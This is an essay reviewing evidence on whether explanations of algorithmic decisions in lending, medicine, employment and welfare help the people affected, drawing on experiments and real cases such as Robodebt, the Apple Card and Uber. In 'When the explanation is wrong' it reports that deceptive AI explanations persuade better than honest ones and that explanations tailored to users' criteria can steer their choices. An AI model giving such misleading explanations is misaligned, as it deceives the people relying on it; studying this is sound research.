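*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to counterfactual explanations, LIME or another method that scores parts of the image. Understanding, trust and satisfaction were highest in the counterfactual group. This supports Wachter and colleagues' suggestion that people can use a counterfactual without learning how the model works.

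But people may also read too much into an explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) showed people several explanations of an AI's score for an applicant called Alex. It then asked them questions that not every explanation could answer, and had them predict a second applicant's score from Alex's explanations alone. People drew conclusions that the explanations did not support. Ana would make the same mistake if she took her share of −6 for income as a forecast of what a raise would do. The researchers' first remedy was a program that answered questions with a more suitable explanation. It did not tell people that their earlier conclusion was unfounded, so they could have kept believing it alongside the new information.

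*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) is the experiment closest to Ana's situation. The researchers showed 267 people a fictional loan approval procedure and varied whether it included explanations, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. Explanations made people think the lender informed applicants more fairly. The right to contest made them think the procedure was fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either judgement, and some participants' answers suggest that it may make a procedure look less consistent and more biased.

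People seem to value explanations and appeals for different reasons, and a lender can't make up for the lack of one by offering the other. Even with an appeal, people could feel they had little say in the procedure or influence on the result. Vredenburgh would expect this, because an appeal gives people no say in the rules.

#### Would justifications do better?

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people need to know the norms and values behind a system as well as how it works. They think such justifications would help people decide whether to accept or contest a result. One of their examples is a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers. A justification could set out arguments for and against the claim that misclassification harms people, instead of listing the features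 that mattered.

Kolářová and Schmude don't test these justifications in their position paper, but they cite a 2019 project in which people affected by a food donation system chose which values it should prioritize, such as income or travel time. This made them more willing to accept decisions that sent donations elsewhere. Ana, however, would only read about the priorities, without helping to set them.

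Henning and Langenbach's daycare letters allow a rough comparison of explanation and justification, because the rule in them included a purpose, care close to home. Averaged over officials and computers, stating the rule raised fairness ratings by 0.69 points, and stating both the rule and the cause of the refusal raised them by 1.46. The facts of the case therefore added at least as much as the rule and its purpose. Since few people object to care close to home, this result can't show what would happen with a rule that people find unreasonable. A proper test would give some refused applicants an explanation, some a justification and some both, and would include rules that deserve to be contested.

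#### Whether a challenge succeeds

None of these experiments followed anyone through an appeal, so they did not directly test the most important part of Vredenburgh's case, that explanations help people correct mistakes.

There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that explanations help people. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes a rejected loan applicant who accepts the lender's judgement and wants to become creditworthy from one who says she already is. The paper finds that counterfactuals, LIME and similar methods are of limited value to the second applicant. They may reveal that the model makes errors, but she has to show that it made one in her case. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that if a person makes the final decision, the applicant also needs to know how that person used the model's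 recommendation.

Ana can point out this kind of error because she knows the missed payment isn't hers. An applicant whose file is correct but whose score is unfairly low would learn from a counterfactual only which facts had lowered her score.

### People who work with a system's advice

The lender could have an employee review each refusal. Explanations would improve this review if they helped the employee tell good advice from bad, but Buijsman doubts that the usual methods of explanation do.

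Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Paid members of the public, not professionals, estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a weighted sum much like Ana's. The model they saw had either two features or eight, and showed either its weights or only the predicted price. Nearly all the predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

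People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. They could have done better by following the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the people using it.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't, even though the cause of the error was on their screen.

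When people made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

This isn't evidence against interpretable models themselves, since both groups saw predictions from the same simple model. But it suggests the lender shouldn't simply put the formula on a loan officer's screen. The officer should assess Ana's application before seeing her score, and the screen should flag anything unusual, such as a missed payment in an otherwise clean record.

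#### Doctors and biased advice

Trained professionals might use explanations better than members of the public. Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations in 2022 and 2023 with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Of the clinicians, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations that highlighted parts of an image, and 231 saw predictions without explanations.

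According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians who saw a normal model's predictions with explanations were 4.4 points more accurate than they were unaided. When the predictions came from a deliberately biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour concludes that researchers need to develop better explanation tools. They may succeed, but there is little evidence that today's explanations protect patients from a biased model.

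In other medical experiments, explanations added little to the benefit of the AI's prediction. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Highlighting the relevant parts of the scan raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. The review rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias.

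*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the advice in that experiment was correct. A clinician who followed every recommendation without reading the explanation would have got a perfect score. Because more trust in the advice would improve accuracy, the experiment can't show whether explanations help clinicians judge when to trust it.

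### Hundreds of experiments together

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as

g = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ typical spread of individual results

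with a small correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a g of −0.23. If loan officers' scores on a test typically differed by 10 points, a g of −0.23 would mean 2.3 points fewer. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more than whether the AI's answers came with explanations. In one set of experiments, people recognised fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they scored 69%. With photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. A loan officer who is poor at judging credit could therefore make an accurate system's decisions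 worse by reviewing them.

In October 2026, the same researchers published a larger analysis, covering only generative AI, which AI agents carry out and keep up to date (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better overall than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, however, people gained more from the AI when it provided an explanation.

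That could mean that explanations from newer systems are more useful, or that they are more persuasive. If the AI is usually better than the person, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their scores, including an empty explanation. Comparing the person and AI together with whichever does better alone would be more informative, but only 171 of the results allow it, and Vaccaro and colleagues report the benefit of explanations only for the comparison with people alone. They also warn that these analyses are exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

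Dividing the work between people and AI seems more promising. They did better on both comparisons when they handled different parts of a task. This is also only a correlation, but it fits Buijsman's proposal that a computer should approve clear cases and leave the rest to people.

### When the explanation is wrong

Reviewers have trouble catching AI errors that look plausible. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested AI help for people who report illegal content online. It compared conventional explanations with "evaluative" AI, which gives evidence for and against the options instead of arguing for one answer. When the AI was wrong, errors the researchers classed as near misses lowered accuracy most, and those classed as out of scope lowered it least. Evaluative AI did not stop people from removing too much when the AI applied the rules too broadly. When the AI was right,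 the median decision took 236 seconds with evaluative AI and 204 seconds with conventional explanations.

Even unsophisticated false explanations can be effective. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports the finding stated in its title and warns that such systems can strengthen belief in misinformation. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, studied a subtler influence by giving 167 people explanations that matched the participants' own decision criteria to varying degrees. The influence on their choices depended on the task. A lender could use this method to explain a refusal to a cautious applicant in terms of risk and to an ambitious one in terms of income, whatever the actual reasons.

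These results weaken Kim and Routledge's claim that readiness to explain is a sign of trustworthiness, unless an auditor checks the explanations.

### How far the results apply to Ana

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that its researchers had assumed participants would read all the AI's explanations in detail, and found from the data that this was wrong. Someone who earns a few dollars for an online task has little reason to study an explanation. Ana has a strong reason, and while most of these experiments lasted a single sitting, she has several weeks to reread her letter, show it to a friend and check it against her bank statements.

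Participants only imagined the stakes, which may also explain why Yurrita and colleagues found no difference between a loan for a holiday and a loan for a home. In *AutoAnalysis*, paid online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. Such experiments may therefore underestimate how much a good explanation would help a real applicant. They may also underestimate the harm from a bad explanation, because lenders, unlike researchers, might have an interest in misleading people.

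The obvious remedy is to randomise whether real refusal letters include an explanation and count the mistakes that applicants uncover, but this takes far more people than a laboratory study. If explanations raised the number of corrected mistakes from 150 to 200 in every 10,000 refusals, as supposed earlier, researchers would need about 10,800 refused applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Yurrita and colleagues had 267 participants in total. A large lender or a regulator could run such a trial within its ordinary business by changing only the letters.

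## What people receive from systems in use, and what they ask for

Outside experiments, people who ask for an explanation usually want to act on it, and the organisation that answers may have something to lose. Most well-documented cases are disputes that reached courts and newspapers because somebody thought a decision was wrong. They are a good guide to how explanations fail but not to how often, because mistakes that are quickly cleared up by letter leave no public record.

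### The Apple Card

Kim and Routledge use the case of David Hansson, who complained on Twitter in November 2019 about his wife's credit limit. A co-founder of Apple replied that he and his wife had had the same experience. Within days, Goldman Sachs reviewed both women's files again and raised their limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made new cardholders wait six months before they could appeal against their limit.

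The New York State Department of Financial Services then investigated whether the bank discriminated against women. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), staff analysed nearly 400,000 applications and found that men and women with equivalent credit records had similar results. They found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through rules that only looked neutral.

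The regulator also asked the bank to explain its decision about each person who had complained of discrimination. The bank did so every time, naming factors such as income, debts and missed payments. So the model was apparently not the black box that Hansson suspected. The regulator concluded that the decisions appeared consistent with the bank's credit policy. Comparing decisions with the policy is a weaker check than changing each factor and rerunning the model.

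The applicants had not received these reasons. American law requires lenders to explain refusals, but not why a successful applicant gets a low limit. The bank had given Jamie Hansson a card, so she had no legal claim to an explanation. Many complainants believed that couples who share their finances should get the same terms. The investigators found that such spouses typically had different credit scores, and that sometimes only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. The bank might have prevented much of the suspicion by telling the complainants this.

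No explanation of a single credit limit could have shown whether the bank treated women as a group worse than men. The New York State Department of Financial Services could check this with its analysis, but only for men and women with equivalent credit records. If women more often have thin records because the mortgage is in the husband's name, the analysis does not capture that disadvantage. The department itself warns that lawful credit scores can reflect past discrimination.

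In June 2020, Apple and the bank started a programme that gives some refused applicants steps to take, such as paying off overdue debts, and approves them if they complete the steps. This is close to Wachter and colleagues' idea of treating a counterfactual explanation as a promise. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had joined and the bank had approved nearly 5,000. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those approved would have qualified anyway.

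### Teachers who could not check their scores

Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and used the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. The company that owned the program kept its formulas secret. When the teachers' union and several teachers sued, their expert could not reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers that it couldn't recalculate a single teacher's score because doing so might change everyone else's.

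In 2017, a federal judge allowed the teachers' main constitutional claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. He thought the proper remedy was to stop the district from basing dismissals on scores that nobody could check, rather than to make the company reveal its secrets. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores while teachers could not verify them.

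The teachers won protection without receiving an explanation, which supports Karlan and Kugelberg's view that another safeguard may serve people better. But they won it because the district could not give them an explanation they could check. The district could have kept using the scores if the teachers had had no claim to check them.

In Washington, Sarah Wysocki lost her job in 2011 because of her IMPACT rating, although her classroom reviews were good. She suspected that staff at her pupils' previous schools had altered the pupils' answers to raise their scores, which would make the pupils seem to have fallen back under her. She could not prove it, and the district let the dismissal stand. She already understood the relevant part of the method, that it measured progress from earlier tests, but she needed an investigation of those tests.

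### Welfare debts calculated from an average

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that Vredenburgh discusses, used an even simpler rule than Ana's lender. A computer took a person's annual income from tax records. Unless she supplied payslips, it divided that income equally among the year's 26 fortnights and used the result to check whether she had received too much in benefits.

Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. The computer would record an income of A$500 for every fortnight of the year, including those when she earned nothing, and issue a repayment demand. A general explanation of the rule would be enough for her to see the mistake, because she would know when she had worked.

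Journalists and the national ombudsman had described the income averaging by 2017, but the Australian government went on using it. Claimants who wanted to dispute a debt had to find payslips that could be several years old, and many people just paid. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful. In 2020 it promised to repay about A$721 million for some 470,000 debts. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had doubted the method's legality before the scheme began. An explanation of how the computer had calculated a debt would not have revealed those doubts to the claimant.

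### Drivers whom Uber accused of fraud

Uber told four drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal, that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's ruling on their case, reports that nobody from Uber contacted them personally or heard their side. In a related case, six drivers asked for the data behind such accusations, and WageIndicator reports that Uber sent them only a general description in a PDF. Drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, wanted to see the "fraud probability score" it gave them and to know how it allocated journeys.

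Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated every suspected fraud by hand. The judges found that Uber had not shown this review was much more than symbolic. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the judges also counted assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers as automated decisions, so drivers could ask about the logic behind them. The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand or challenge a decision.

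Uber still did not comply fully. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court found that two drivers had received no proper explanation and that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the case, reports that Uber had supplied more information about the human review, which the court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the automated part of the decision. The judge thought Uber might be withholding information deliberately to protect its business model. But she found the explanation to a third driver sufficient, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*, so Uber was evidently able to provide one.

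In 2020, the human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of more than 170 French Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers. In August 2026, it fined Uber almost €825 million more for automatically deactivating accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings.

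The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that the conduct took place from 2018 to 2022, that Uber has since stopped it, and that Uber has appealed. Uber told Reuters that the fine was disproportionate and that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). A fine of this size gives other companies a strong reason to change their systems, but it doesn't give the French drivers an explanation of why Uber blocked their accounts.

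### A public formula and its critics

In 2025, SCHUFA announced a new score that people can add up themselves, a real-world counterpart to Ana's formula. The score runs from 100 to 999 points, and SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent credit score in the world. According to PwC Legal, a person with no payment problems gets 264 points for that alone.

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) analyses complaints that German consumer advice centres recorded between March and May 2026. Many people's ratings had fallen although their finances had not changed. One person with over €300,000 in available funds and no debts scored 695. Some who asked SCHUFA why their rating had dropped received only a general description of the scoring method.

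SCHUFA could not answer them with the general account, because the formula itself had changed. It would have had to explain what counted under the old score as well as what counts now, and the old score was secret.

Other people understood the criteria but objected to losing points for moving house, switching to a cheaper provider or never having needed a credit card. One asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?", which is a request for a justification. These objections are also a sign that publishing the formula worked, because nobody could have objected to the points for the age of a person's oldest credit card without knowing that SCHUFA awarded them. But some people now felt that they had to avoid switching providers to protect their scores. Pamuk feared a similar effect, that advice on getting a better result might restrict people instead of empowering them.

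One complaint concerned a plain error like the one in Ana's file. A man had all the explanation he needed to see that SCHUFA had recorded the wrong length of time at his address, but SCHUFA would correct the entry only if he paid for an official certificate of residence. It also did not tell him where the data had come from.

The advice centres record especially striking cases, and vzbv says these don't show how common the problems are. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, only about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores had moved to the new one, and about half of all customers would do so by the end of 2026. A bank may therefore refuse someone because of an older, secret score, and people adding up their points under the new, public one may not notice.

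### Asking companies that have done nothing wrong

Researchers can avoid relying on disputes for evidence by having ordinary customers send the same request to many companies. Between December 2018 and May 2021, volunteers asked 26 home insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden for information about the automated decisions that set their premiums. All but two replied, though some took longer than the usual month.

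Many insurers' replies named some of the data involved, such as the customer's address and age, but few explained how these affected the price. Two Danish insurers disclosed the exact discounts in the calculation. A Finnish insurer answered that a price was an offer, not a decision, and several others cited business secrets. An insurer's size and age made no visible difference to the quality of its answer. None of the 15 consumer companies in an earlier test explained its algorithms.

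In spring 2021, 12 people sent the same letter to 11 German insurers. Ten insurers eventually replied, nine of them within a month. The other had a data protection address that no employee read. One insurer sent its customer a consent form for advertising. Two customers of the same company received different answers. One got a list of factors, while the other learned how the company multiplied a rate for his area by the size of his home, subtracted discounts and added tax. The best reply listed all the information used and gave figures and percentages, so the customer could see what might lower her premium.

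These insurers were not chosen for bad behaviour, so the results are better evidence of everyday practice than the court cases are. But the results cover only one simple product, and some of the insurers may not have had a legal duty to answer, because the price of home insurance may not affect people significantly enough. Complex models are unlikely to have been the main obstacle to clear answers, since European insurers made little use of AI at the time. Most of the insurers could probably have described their pricing as clearly as the best of them did.

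All these requests were made before the 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. The complaints about SCHUFA suggest that some companies still send general answers to specific questions, but complaints can't show whether replies have improved on average. Sending the insurers the same letter again would be an easy way to find out.

Regulators have also examined what lenders tell people before they apply. In March 2022, the Swedish authority fined Klarna, a bank that lets shoppers pay later. Klarna's privacy notice listed types of data, such as contact and financial details, but not which circumstances always led to a refusal (Mike, 2026, *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*). Ana likewise couldn't tell from a notice reading "we use your payment history" whether one missed payment rules her out.

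Job applicants may not see their full results. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes online assessments in which the employer gets more detailed information than the candidate. One applicant, Kyle Behm, did not know he had been rated "red" until a friend told him.

### What people say they want

People rarely use rights they don't know they have. *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that nearly two in five respondents to a Dutch survey didn't know they were entitled to have a person intervene when a computer makes an important decision about them. None of the 12 German insurance customers had ever used their right to information. Most searched the top of the insurer's website for a way to ask, but the link was at the bottom, under "data protection". They wanted a simple list of steps, and some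 doubted that they would understand the reply.

In BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), European consumer organisations recommend that companies explain decisions without waiting for a request, and that the right to an explanation be clearly linked to the right to complain. This is a campaigning position, not a survey of consumers, but it fits the evidence that many people don't know what to ask for or how. The Dutch data protection authority has asked for comments on 31 pages of draft guidance for organisations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026).

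What people ask for seems to depend on what they can still do. The drivers needed to know the grounds for an accusation so they could answer it. SCHUFA's critics wanted to know what had lowered their score and how to raise it, and the Apple Card applicants wanted a quick way to appeal. None of these records shows people choosing between reasons, a human contact and an appeal. In Yurrita and colleagues' experiment, which comes closer to showing this, explanations and appeals also met different needs.

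People mostly ask questions when a decision disappoints them. Almost all the people who complained to the New York regulator had found credit easy to get before and were surprised by Apple's decision. One of the German customers expected her insurer to ask whether she was unhappy about something. If people ask because they are surprised, complaints will underrepresent people lenders have always refused, even though they may have the most to gain from an explanation.

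The amount of money at stake doesn't reliably predict who will insist on an explanation. The Uber drivers went to court after losing income, but CK fought for years over a phone contract costing €10 a month. She may have cared more about a company calling her uncreditworthy than about the phone.

### What brought results

The accused drivers needed specific explanations. An honest driver can't learn which of his trips looked suspicious from a general account of how Uber detects fraud. The Australians needed only a general explanation because the rule itself was wrong and they had the facts to test it. Women who suspected Goldman Sachs of discrimination needed an audit, since the reasons for each woman's credit limit could be true whether or not women did worse than men overall.

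Publicity got the fastest results. The bank raised two women's credit limits within days because their husbands had large audiences, while the French drivers waited six years for a decision that is still under appeal. A right to an explanation should matter most to people with no audience, but the Amsterdam cases suggest that it will help them little unless a union or a regulator enforces it. In those cases, Uber withheld information even after a court had ordered it to explain.

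The known cases leave out successful explanations, which attract no attention, and mistakes that nobody discovers, so they could overstate or understate how often failures occur. Checks of credit files are more informative because they don't depend on complaints. The New York State Department of Financial Services cites a 2013 finding by the US Federal Trade Commission that 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to make borrowing more expensive.

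Among 10,000 borrowers, that would be about 500 people. Such errors are hard to call rare, which is how Karlan and Kugelberg describe the cases where only an explanation would help. They could answer that most of the 500 need only read their credit reports to find the error, and Americans can get these free every year. But people have to think of checking, and a refusal letter that mentions a missed payment gives someone like Ana a reason to check.
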